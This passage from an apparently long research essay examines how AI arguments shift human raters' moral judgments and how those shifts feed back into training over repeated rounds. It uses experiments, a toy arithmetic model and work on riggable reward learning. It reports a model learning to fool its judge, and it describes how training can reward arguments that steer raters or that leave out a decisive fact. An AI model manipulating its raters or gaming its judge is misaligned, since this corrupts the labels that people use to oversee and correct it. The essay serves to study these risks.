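The third experiment, with 663 people, gave only selfish advice and varied the reasons for it. One group read reasons for selling the laptop online, such as the value of an extra $100. A second read only a recommendation, padded to the same length by restating the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way.

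These numbers give an estimate of uptake if the advice is treated as recommending the selfish end of the slider. People who read good reasons or no reasons started about 75 points from that end and moved about 8 points toward it, an uptake of about 11%. This is far below the 50% in the example of the aunt.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. The data fit this conclusion, but the experiment has two limits as evidence about raters. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of about 9 points in the final answers, so they could have missed a 3-point gain from good reasons. The bad reasons were also absurd, and the experiments didn't test subtler ones, such as an argument that dwells on the aunt's fear and leaves out her daughter, which would easily seem good enough.

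The good reasons were also familiar. Everyone already knows that $300 is more than $200, so a recommendation to take the money may be enough to bring the argument to mind. A rater who is told that the aunt will probably die within a day learns something they could not have worked out alone. Such evidence may matter much more than a restated argument, and these experiments don't rule that out. They also attached every argument to an explicit recommendation, so they don't show how far the same reasons would have moved people without one. Teng's chatbot gave considerations without a verdict, but the experiment had no group that received only a verdict.

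Distrusting AI advisors does not protect people much from their influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, yet tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on moral rules rather than consequences. A dissertation by Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors in four studies of moral decisions. Its results suggest that people were more willing to accept advice that fitted the norms they already held.

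### Influence that outlasts the help

Carry-over is the part of the shift in a rater's judgments that remains when the rater later works without AI help. It matters to companies that train on labels because, if it is large, even labels given without help will reflect what the AI told raters earlier.

The clearest evidence comes from simple visual tasks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 people glanced at groups of 12 faces and said whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder on average, but the participants said "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time on new faces.

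The model exaggerated the tendency because the labels were noisy. When the evidence in the data is unreliable, a model can improve its predictions by favoring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random labels that leaned towards "sad" by 3 points, after which its output was "sad" every time. When they used accurate labels with the same lean, the model also leaned by 3 points. Moral labels are usually noisy too, because raters disagree.

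A new group then judged 300 sets of faces with the biased model as a partner. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the two answers differed. Their first answers also shifted, even though they gave them before seeing the model's answer for that set. They said "sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. This increase did not appear when the researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the model.

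Here, people's beliefs about their partner affected how often they changed their answers. They did so in 32% of disagreements when they thought another person's answers came from an AI, but in only 17% when they thought the AI's answers came from a person. In the moral experiments, by contrast, naming an AI or a human as the source made little difference. One plausible reason is that people expect a computer to be better than they are at averaging 12 faces, but not at judging moral dilemmas.

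Carry-over can also be useful. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points led people to overestimate too, and in a longer version of the task their bias reached an average of about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's. People seem to learn from a partner whether it is right or wrong. The researchers could tell whether the algorithm was right because they knew how many dots were moving to the right.

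One experiment came closer to measuring social attitudes. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men made up 85% of the managers it generated. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was a financial manager. The choices of people who had looked at abstract patterns instead did not change.

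Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They trained a model on people's answers and measured its influence on new people, but did not train another model on the new people's answers. The growth in bias they measured occurred within individuals over a few hundred trials. Their main tasks also took seconds and involved no arguments from either side, so bias may not grow the same way in someone who spends 15 minutes deciding whether to lie to an aunt.

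Opinions about public issues can shift even when AI only helps with the wording. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be legal, while an autocomplete tool offered text that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that side. A Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale. According to Scientific American, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Teng and colleagues add that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

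This persuasion result also applies to a mistake a company could easily make when it collects labels. A company that asks raters to explain each moral rating in a text box might add an autocomplete tool to save time, regard it as a typing aid, and record the ratings as unassisted.

In several of these experiments, people underestimated how much the AI had influenced them. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants in an earlier trolley experiment by Krügel's team said the advice had not affected their answers. Most participants in the last of Landes's experiments said they would have given the same answer anyway. Glickman and Sharot's participants thought the accurate dot-counting algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, when the two had influenced them equally. A company therefore has to measure how much its AI moves raters by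 comparing their ratings with ratings that people gave without the AI, not by asking the raters.

### From volunteers to paid raters

Moral judgments appear to shift modestly when people rate on a scale and much more when they make a yes-or-no choice. Ratings in the experiments by Teng and by Landes moved by roughly 6% to 18% of the scale's length, while opposite recommendations in the trolley experiment produced gaps of 43 to 59 percentage points. The dilemma may explain part of this difference, but large gaps are also expected when many people are nearly undecided, because a small influence can then change their choice. Raters who compare two replies for a reward model are making choices, so the shifts in ratings could understate the effect on training data.

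Paid raters also work under conditions that none of the moral experiments reproduced. They may judge hundreds of items for one company, with help from the same model each time, while the longest exposure in the moral experiments was four five-minute conversations. If moral judgments resemble judgments of faces, the model's influence would grow with repetition. But raters could just as well learn from experience where the model tends to go wrong, which people who used AdviceAI for ten minutes did not have time to do.

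Raters' incentives also differ from volunteers'. A volunteer loses nothing by disagreeing with a chatbot about a laptop, but a rater whose pay or future work depends on matching other raters has a reason to choose the answer they will probably choose. If all the raters can see the AI's suggestion, that suggestion is the obvious choice. Schroeder and colleagues suggest studying whether different payment schemes would make annotators approve suggestions more quickly. But many raters work from written guidelines, which might give them a firmer basis for disagreeing than most volunteers had.

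These experiments used models that are now old, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. Newer models may write more persuasive arguments, particularly if training rewards them for it. They may also give better advice, in which case some of the additional change in people's judgments would be an improvement. None of the moral experiments could distinguish persuasiveness from good advice, because the researchers measured whether people moved towards the advice and had no independent way to establish whether they should have.

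## When does the influence fade over training rounds, and when does it build up?

If AI arguments shift one batch of labels by a few points, the shift matters little if later batches undo it. This happens when raters' own views are the same at the start of every round and the AI argues only for the view it holds. If one of these conditions fails, the influence lasts, and if both fail, it can keep growing.

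### A small model with four outcomes

The simple arithmetic model below shows why. It is an invented illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers together in a real training programme.

Take the question about the dying aunt again, with the lie rated from 0 to 100. Without help, raters would give it a rating of h. The AI's own view is m, but its arguments push raters towards m + d, where d is the slant. Raters move a fraction a of the way there, which is the uptake. Their label is therefore

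y = (1 − a)h + a(m + d)

The company trains the next model on these labels, so the next model's view is y. Raters also keep a fraction c of the movement, which is the carry-over, so before the next round their own view is

new h = h + c(y − h)

In every case below, the raters start at 40, the model starts at 60 and uptake is one half. The table shows the label after each round, and that label becomes the next model's view.

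| Round | Uptake only | Slant of 5 | Carry-over of 0.2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 52.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 48.8 | 46 | 50 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 54.4 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 62.8 |

With uptake alone, the influence fades. If raters start from 40 and the model argues for 60, an uptake of 0.5 puts the first label at 50. The next model then argues for 50, and the raters still start from 40, so the next label is 45. Each round halves the remaining distance from 40. With higher uptake, the labels still move back toward 40, but more slowly. At an uptake of 0.9, the 20-point gap takes 22 rounds to shrink to 2 points.

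With a slant of 5, the labels settle at 45. A model trained to 45 argues for 50, the raters move halfway from 40 to 50, and the label is 45 again. The labels settle at h + d × a / (1 − a), where h is the raters' own view, d is the slant and a is the uptake. A slant of 5 would shift the settled label by only 0.6 points at the 11% uptake estimated earlier from the laptop dilemma of Landes and colleagues, but by 45 points at 90% uptake. A company watching only the labels would see them stop moving and might conclude that 45 was its raters' own view.

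Carry-over without slant permanently shifts the raters' own view. That view is 42 after the first round and 42.8 after the second, and the influence stops once the raters and the model agree at about 43.3. The level at which they agree depends on the model's starting point. If the model had started at 80, they would have agreed at about 46.7. In the two columns without carry-over, the starting point doesn't affect the final result.

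With both the slant and the carry-over, the raters' views never settle. The slant puts each label above the raters' own view, and the raters keep a fifth of the difference, so the next round starts higher. After the early rounds, everything rises by c × a × d / (1 − a(1 − c)), or about 0.83 points, per round.

In the early rounds, the label falls from 52.5 to 49.5 while the model closes most of its original gap with the raters, so someone who stopped checking after round three would think the influence was fading. The label then climbs, passes the model's original 60 in round 17, and would reach 100 in about round 65 if raters were willing to go that far.

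They probably wouldn't be. The model assumes that uptake stays the same no matter how far the suggestion is from a rater's view, and people may well dismiss an extreme suggestion. It also leaves out the reasons, so it can't show whether a permanent shift is an improvement.

Influence can carry over from one training round to the next even if the company hires new raters, because they may have talked to its chatbot at home. This can happen even if nobody slanted the chatbot on purpose.

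### Retraining against a fixed human view

The uptake-only column is an instance of a general result. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies systems whose predictions change the data that later train them, such as a video site that shows people what it predicts they will watch. In the simplest version, each new predictor is

new f = α f* + β f

where f is the current predictor and β is the strength of its influence on the data. The term f* is what Hardt calls a stable signal, a part of the outcome that the predictor doesn't affect, such as the quality of the video. Replace f* with the raters' view, α with 1 − a and β with a, and this is the uptake-only case.

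Hardt proves that if β is between −1 and 1, retraining converges to a multiple of the stable signal, however weak that signal is. If clicks depend 90% on how a site ranks its items and 10% on their quality, repeated retraining still eventually settles on quality. At β = 1 there is no stable point. Above 1, penalizing large predictions can restore convergence, but the result then needs rescaling.

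This is encouraging for argument-assisted labels, because even very high uptake isn't fatal. But it depends on f* staying the same. With carry-over, the model's earlier arguments change f*, the view that was supposed to be the fixed point.

Hardt also estimates the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining, by dividing the second change in the model's view by the first. In the uptake-only case the view goes from 60 to 50 to 45, so the ratio is −5 / −10, or 0.5, which is the uptake. We can then calculate the settling point without running more rounds, as (50 − 0.5 × 60) / (1 − 0.5) = 40.

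A company applying the same calculation to the other columns could miss the slant or the carry-over. With slant alone, the view goes from 60 to 52.5 to 48.75. The calculation correctly predicts that it will settle at 45, but does not reveal that the raters' own view is 40. With slant and carry-over together, the view goes from 60 to 52.5 to 50. The estimated settling point is 48.75, but the labels never reach it, since they turn upwards at 49.5. Hardt warns that two steps are not enough to identify the feedback when the data's response to the model changes over time, as it does here. To find the slant or the carry-over, a company has to know what raters would have answered without the AI.

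### Counting the same belief twice

The small model treats uptake as a constant. In practice, people may give more weight to an AI that sounds more confident, and the AI may sound more confident because it has learned from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this feedback loop.

In one theoretical model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, μ. At every step, each person takes a new noisy measurement of μ. People don't talk to one another, but each tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result, and each person combines the broadcast with their own measurements. The AI discounts each person's confidence by a trust weight λ₁, and each person discounts the AI's by λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and a weight of 0 means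 ignoring it.

The mistake is treating each opinion as independent evidence. Suppose a rater leans slightly towards allowing the deathbed lie and tells the AI so. The AI's next argument leans slightly that way too. The rater takes it as a second opinion and becomes surer, and the AI then learns from a surer rater, even though neither has any new evidence about whether the lie is acceptable.

Whether the influence fades or builds up depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, the factor by which recycled confidence is multiplied each time it goes from the people to the AI and back. If this factor is below 1, the recycled part fades and everyone's belief converges to μ. If it is above 1, the recycled part grows exponentially and soon outweighs the real measurements, which arrive at a steady pace and so justify confidence that grows only linearly. Qiu and colleagues prove that the beliefs then settle, with probability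 1, on a value other than μ.

When there are many people, even small weights can cross the threshold. With 100 people and one AI, weights of 0.11 in both directions give a product of 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. After 20 round trips, recycled confidence has grown about 45-fold. In the researchers' numerical runs, beliefs converged to the truth when the product was 0.9, became overconfident at exactly 1.0, and froze at false values at 1.1.

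In the small model, this corresponds to uptake creeping towards 1. As the AI's apparent confidence grows, each person gives relatively less weight to their own measurements, until the human view that would have pulled everyone back has almost no influence. The group's view then stops changing wherever the noise in its early measurements happened to leave it, even if the AI has no slant or view of its own.

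How worrying this is depends on whether an AI adds up its users' confidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the AI instead averages its users' reports, so that λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1), the threshold becomes λ₂ > 1, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross it. A reward model trained on a million labels is not obviously a million times more confident than one trained on a single label, so the worrying case may not describe real training. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the error, since "other than μ" includes values very close to μ.

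A bigger difficulty for moral labels is that the theorem assumes a true value μ exists and that everybody keeps getting noisy evidence of it. This fits a question like how many dying patients regret not having been told they were dying. It fits the question of whether to lie to them only if moral questions have true answers and people's intuitions are some evidence of them. Without a true value, "false belief" has no meaning in the theorem, but the same mechanism could still make a group certain of a view it reached by accident, without any new evidence. If raters differ because their values differ, rather than because their measurements are noisy, the loop would also erase differences that were never errors.

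Teaching an AI where its evidence came from might reduce the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a test in which simulated people repeated an AI's reports back to it without adding anything new. The more confident the model was, the more of these echoes it received. Training models to give less weight to inherited reports cut the drift and two related errors by 65% to 91% on average, depending on the measure and the model. But the test ran for only three rounds, and it was known which reports were echoes, whereas a rater's label doesn't show how much of it came from the AI's own argument.

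### Simulated forum users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in natural language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to argue with them. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The same model played an authority that could read the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views according to a preset level of trust in it. GPT-4.1 then placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

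Over 200 rounds, opinions bunched together on all four topics and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and finished around 0.9. In one exchange, an agent who thought Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy consulted the authority once and then believed that her resilience justified staying.

The instructions account for some of this. They told the agents that the authority had expertise and that they themselves were keen to learn, and required them to answer in under ten words and take an unambiguous stance. The agents therefore couldn't say that a question was complicated, as people can. Unlike the people in the theorem, they also received no fresh evidence between rounds. And because one model played every role, the point where they converged may reflect that model's own leaning on the question. The simulation shows that a loop like this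 can produce agreement and extreme views, but it provides little evidence about how strongly the loop would influence real raters.

To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models on one website over a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, arranged the concepts in a tree from general to specific, and scored how spread out the users' concepts were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). Their main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

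If people and models were narrowing each other's views, the diversity of value-laden concepts in their conversations should fall over time. It fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved different kinds of work to the two models, but say that this wouldn't explain such a large difference on moral and political topics.

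Their other test looked for a sudden bend in the trend on the days when the site switched to a newer model version. Other influences usually change gradually, so a bend on that day suggests the switch caused it. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Other measures agreed less well, and only two of the six showed a significant downturn at the last GPT-3.5 update. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for who they were, what language they used and how long they had been using the site. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but the fall was significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

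Even a clear bend would be weak evidence of a loop. A new version may be better at some tasks, which changes what people ask it even if it learned nothing from their earlier conversations. The analysis doesn't show that these users' views entered the new version's training. It also counts topics rather than opinions. If a thousand people asked about lying to a dying relative in one week, the diversity of concepts would drop even if they disagreed completely about the answer. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

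### Learners who learn from learners

If the simulated forum did drift towards the leanings of the model that played every part, an older theorem would explain it. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns a language from the previous person's examples and then provides examples for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, which is how likely they consider each possible language before hearing any examples, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

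If every learner has the same prior and adopts a language with exactly the probability they assign to it, a chain of learners who each learn from the one before provably converges to the prior. What the first learner heard makes no difference in the long run, because it enters the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner. Hearing more data slows the convergence but doesn't change the result.

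A made-up chain of moral learners shows how quickly influence can fade. Suppose everyone starts out 60% inclined to accept the deathbed lie. Each learner hears one judgment from the previous learner, which reports that person's view correctly 80% of the time. The first person firmly rejects the lie. The chance of accepting it is 39% for the second person, 53% for the third, 57% for the fourth and 59% for the fifth. It then approaches the starting 60%, so the first person's view has almost no effect after four steps.

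Learners who always adopt the most probable hypothesis can instead exaggerate a weak preference, so that over a wide range a slight leaning leads to the same outcome as a strong one. The amount of information passed along then also affects the result. This case may be more relevant to AI, since Griffiths and Kalish point out that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis. Choosing this way would also fit the model in Glickman and Sharot's experiments that turned a 3-point lean in noisy labels into the same answer every time.

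For a company that trains on moral labels, the prior is whatever leaning each new model brings from its earlier training, mostly on internet text. Like a slant, that leaning acts again in every round. Griffiths and Kalish expected their result to apply beyond language, to legends, religious concepts and social norms. But their chain contains only one kind of learner. The loop with raters alternates between models and people, whose priors differ, so the theorem doesn't establish where they would end up. It also has no equivalent of the independent views that raters bring to every round, and those views are why influence fades in the uptake-only case.

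Experiments with people and with language models support the idea that the influence of the starting point fades. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a study in which each person learned how two quantities were related from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations, the answers followed a rising straight line, whatever the original relationship. Guo and colleagues also trained two open language models on their own output for ten generations, starting each generation from the same base model and so with the same leanings. They scored how systematically sentence structure followed meaning. With ordinary text, the score reached 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With artificially regular text, it started higher, at 0.52, and still fell to 0.33.

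Keeping the 70% of each generation's text that scored best on tests of whether it communicated its content prevented the decline, while keeping a random 70% did not. A larger language model did the scoring, and the effect held with a scorer from a different model family. It is much harder to say what such a test would be for moral labels.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains like these to reveal the priors of language models. A company could run its own model in such a chain on the question about the aunt, without raters, to see where the model's leaning would take the labels if nobody resisted. The result would need careful interpretation, because neural networks are not Bayesian learners and a long chain can end in model collapse, in which models forget rare cases.

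### What fresh data changes

In most of these results, the outcome depends on whether each round includes input from outside the loop. In Hardt's analysis, that input is the stable signal. The chain of learners receives no outside input, and the influence of the starting data disappears.

Raw ratings are the obvious outside source for labels, but their effect depends on who gives them. In the earlier case with both slant and carry-over, if half of each training set consists of raw ratings from the same raters, the climb slows from 0.83 to about 0.59 points a round. It doesn't stop, because the raters' unassisted view is also moving. If the raw ratings instead come from other people, whom the AI has never influenced and who stay at 40, the climb stops after about thirty rounds, with the model at 45 and the assisted raters at 50.

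The share of fresh data affects how far views shift before they settle. If only a fifth of the training data comes from uninfluenced people, the model settles at 60 and the assisted raters at 65. Without any slant, even a small share would eventually bring everyone back to 40. In this setup, a little fresh data is therefore enough to guarantee that the shift has a limit, but that limit may not be one anybody would want.

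Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion for systems that learn from people's choices. In their model, users pick their favourites from an AI's outputs, the AI trains on the favourites, and the users' tastes move a little towards whatever the AI now produces, which is a form of carry-over. If the AI trains only on the favourites, any output with a big enough initial advantage takes over completely. Choosing favours the leading output more strongly than averaging does. A rating of 50 lies between the rater's view and the AI's, but if users pick comforting replies slightly more often than candid ones, the next model writes more comforting replies, and users then choose from a set that already contains more of them.

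In an experiment with an image generator and simulated users, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users initially preferred aeroplanes. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. Changing how quickly the users' tastes adapted did not prevent the takeover, which suggests that repeated selection was the main cause. When 90% of each training set came from real photographs spread evenly over ten categories, the proportions stayed close to even whichever category the users initially preferred.

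Wei and colleagues also prove that with enough outside data the system ends at the same point wherever it starts. But their proof relies on worst-case bounds, and with the settings of the image experiment it would cover only training sets in which the AI's own output made up less than about one part in ten billion. The stability at 10% is therefore an experimental finding, over 20 rounds and with simulated users. They had more success choosing which real data to add. A mix weighted towards the four categories at risk kept all of them above a target of 8%, even though two-thirds of the training set came from the AI. With an even mix, all four missed the target when only half of the training set came from the AI.

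How quickly the influence fades also depends on whether the company keeps its old labels. Hardt compares two policies for language models that train partly on their own output. If each training set contains only new material, half of it from real people, the model's distance from the human data halves every round. If the company instead adds the same mix to a pool and never discards anything, the distance shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many rounds. Under this second policy, each round's new labels have to outweigh all the earlier ones, including those that the company's earlier models influenced.

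## Can training teach a model to choose arguments that change its own labels?

The arithmetic model of training rounds included a fixed slant of 5 points in the AI's arguments, but no source for it. A slant can arise by accident, for example if a model happens to write more fluently about comfort than about candour. It can also come from training that rewards the model when raters change their minds. The two kinds might look the same in one batch of labels. But training that rewards persuasion keeps pushing the model towards more persuasive arguments, so the slant it produces can grow, while an accidental slant has no particular reason to.

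### Where the reward comes from

A company might collect labels, fit a reward model to them, freeze the reward model, and then train its main model to write replies that score well. An earlier model's arguments may have influenced some of the labels, but the new model's replies can't change labels that are already stored, so training can't reward it for doing so.

The new model can still learn to exploit mistakes in the frozen reward model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. As training went on, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to fool the judge. A company that notices this can collect new labels to correct the mistake and fit a new reward model. But if the main model also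 influences raters, those labels may contain the same mistake.

Training rewards a model for changing its own labels when its argument affects a rater's judgment and that judgment is then used to train it. For example, a company might ask its model for a reply and an argument in the reply's favour, show both to a rater, and train the model on the rater's approval. Replies with persuasive arguments get more approval, so the model learns to produce such arguments. Asking raters to grade the arguments themselves may not avoid this, because people who have just changed their minds will often say that the argument was a good one. CriticGPT's contractors could check a critique against bugs they had inserted, but raters of moral arguments have no known answer to check an argument against.

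Selection can have the same effect even if no one trains the argument writer. Suppose a model can show raters one of two one-sided arguments before a reply that condones lying to the aunt. Suppose 70% of raters approve the reply after the argument about her fear, and 40% approve it after the argument about her daughter abroad. At first the model uses each argument half the time, and the next version copies the mix of arguments that preceded approved replies. That mix has 70 arguments about fear for every 40 about the daughter, so the next version uses the fear argument 64% of the time. The odds of using it multiply by 1.75 each round, so after five rounds the model uses it 94% of the time.

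Companies collect enough labels to detect much smaller differences. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 40 ratings of each argument to tell 70% approval from 40%, and roughly 1,600 of each to tell 55% from 50%.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem mathematically for an agent that learns what it should aim for while it is already acting. In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts whatever the parent says. If the answer is "banker", becoming a banker earns 10 points, and if the answer is "doctor", becoming a doctor earns 1 point. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child in effect chooses the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

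Let h be the full history of what the agent did and observed, π the policy by which it chooses its actions, and P(R | h) the probability that it ends up with reward function R after that history. The reward it can expect to learn is

average learned reward = Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

The learning process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter, which means that

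P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ is one way the world might be. The history gives the agent evidence about which μ is real, and μ determines the reward. If both parents are bound to give the same answer, asking either one tells the child that answer without changing it.

In the aunt example, suppose that a rater's approval leads the model to learn a reward for condoning the lie, C, and that disapproval leads it to learn a reward for gentle honesty, H. The average learned reward is 0.7C + 0.3H with the fear argument and 0.4C + 0.6H with the daughter argument. The model's choice of argument changes the average, so the process is riggable. Suppose instead that the model asks raters whether they would want to know in the aunt's place, and that the question only brings out a view they already hold. If half of them hold each view, the average is 0.5C + 0.5H. Each label reflects a view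 that the question didn't change, so the process is uninfluenceable.

A model that maximises its reward in a riggable process can choose an argument that leaves it worse off whichever reward it ends up with. Suppose it can earn 10 points under C, because comforting replies are easy to write well, and 1 point under H. The fear argument then earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 points on average, and the daughter argument earns 4.6. If the model lost 2 points under either reward for using the fear argument, it would still choose it, because 5.3 is more than 4.6. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent in an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that any riggable process can lead to one if the rewards are suitably relabelled.

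They also trained simple agents on the career example. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed formally undecided and pursued money, which was worth 4.9 points under its own measure and −0.1 under the reward it would have learned by asking. A model that helps raters could similarly learn never to mention the one fact that would make them decide against it.

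An agent can still influence an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can choose to swap which side's victory it is rewarded for. Each side still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the average doesn't change. But the agent always swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an argument that persuades as many raters to accept the lie as to reject it doesn't change the approval rate, so a company that tracks only that rate will miss every changed label.

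These definitions don't separate good influence from bad. Telling raters that the aunt will probably die within a day also changes the average learned reward, so useful evidence can make the process riggable. One possible answer is to treat the label as evidence of what a rater would think after hearing everything relevant. If raters end up with the same view whichever argument comes first, the arguments have only uncovered a fact about the raters, and the process is uninfluenceable. If approval stays at 70% or 40% depending on the argument, either the raters haven't heard enough or there is no single considered view to uncover. Rawls allowed that even one careful person might not have a single considered view.

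Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn the reward it *would* have learned under a default policy, such as doing nothing. For raters, that means using the labels they would have given without the model's arguments. But the arguments were added to improve on those labels. Two later training methods, decoupled approval and path-specific objectives, try to remove the reward for influence with fewer drawbacks.

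### Whose preferences count when preferences change?

Armstrong and colleagues ask whether an agent can change what it learns. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should aim for if it can change what people want. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation given the current situation and action, and a reward for each step. They add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. An action can change θ as well as the situation, and each θ has its own reward function, so a person may score the same step differently after θ changes.

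In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob hates the idea at first and scores it −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later one +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, three steps of conspiracy theories total +100, so by that measure the AI should convert him. Whether that is right depends on which version of Bob should be the judge, and the paper compares eight answers.

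| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences judge the AI | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early views, and can still cause influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still cause influence |
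| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still cause influence |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

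Carroll and colleagues count any difference between how a person's preferences develop and how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing as influence. Derek is the example behind several of these failures. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that helps him become a poet turns him into someone who objects to what it did.

An argument-assisted label corresponds closely to the final reward, because the company keeps the rater's final view. Carroll and colleagues give the obvious reason for using this reward: people's wants and evaluations tend to become more refined over time. Reflective labels have the same rationale and the same weakness, because the final view counts however the rater arrived at it. Storing the raw rating instead would be like using the initial reward, and would preserve a 40 that the rater marked while thinking of their own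 father's death. A rating given after 15 minutes of thinking alone comes close to the natural shifts reward. It is safe from the model's influence, but the rater might never learn that the aunt has a day to live. Irving and Askell's idealised, fully informed answer is a privileged reward that nobody can observe.

ParetoUD would require that both the rater's earlier self and later self judge the model's help to be at least as good as no help. A rater who marked 40 might agree to hear the doctors' forecast, but would be less likely to agree to hear only about the aunt's fear.

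Another possible remedy is to train the AI to look only a short way ahead. This rules out influence that takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that looking far enough ahead can make influence worthwhile when it leads to higher rewards later. But a short horizon gives little protection here, because the rater reads the argument and marks the number within minutes, and the whole exchange can fit into a single step.

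Carroll and colleagues built their examples to show that each notion can fail, not to estimate how often it would. They also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems welcome. If Bob's −100 were a patient's dread of a therapy they later value, most people would want the AI to go ahead. We can show mathematically that training rewards influence, but someone still has to judge whether that influence is legitimate.

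### What models learn when persuasion pays

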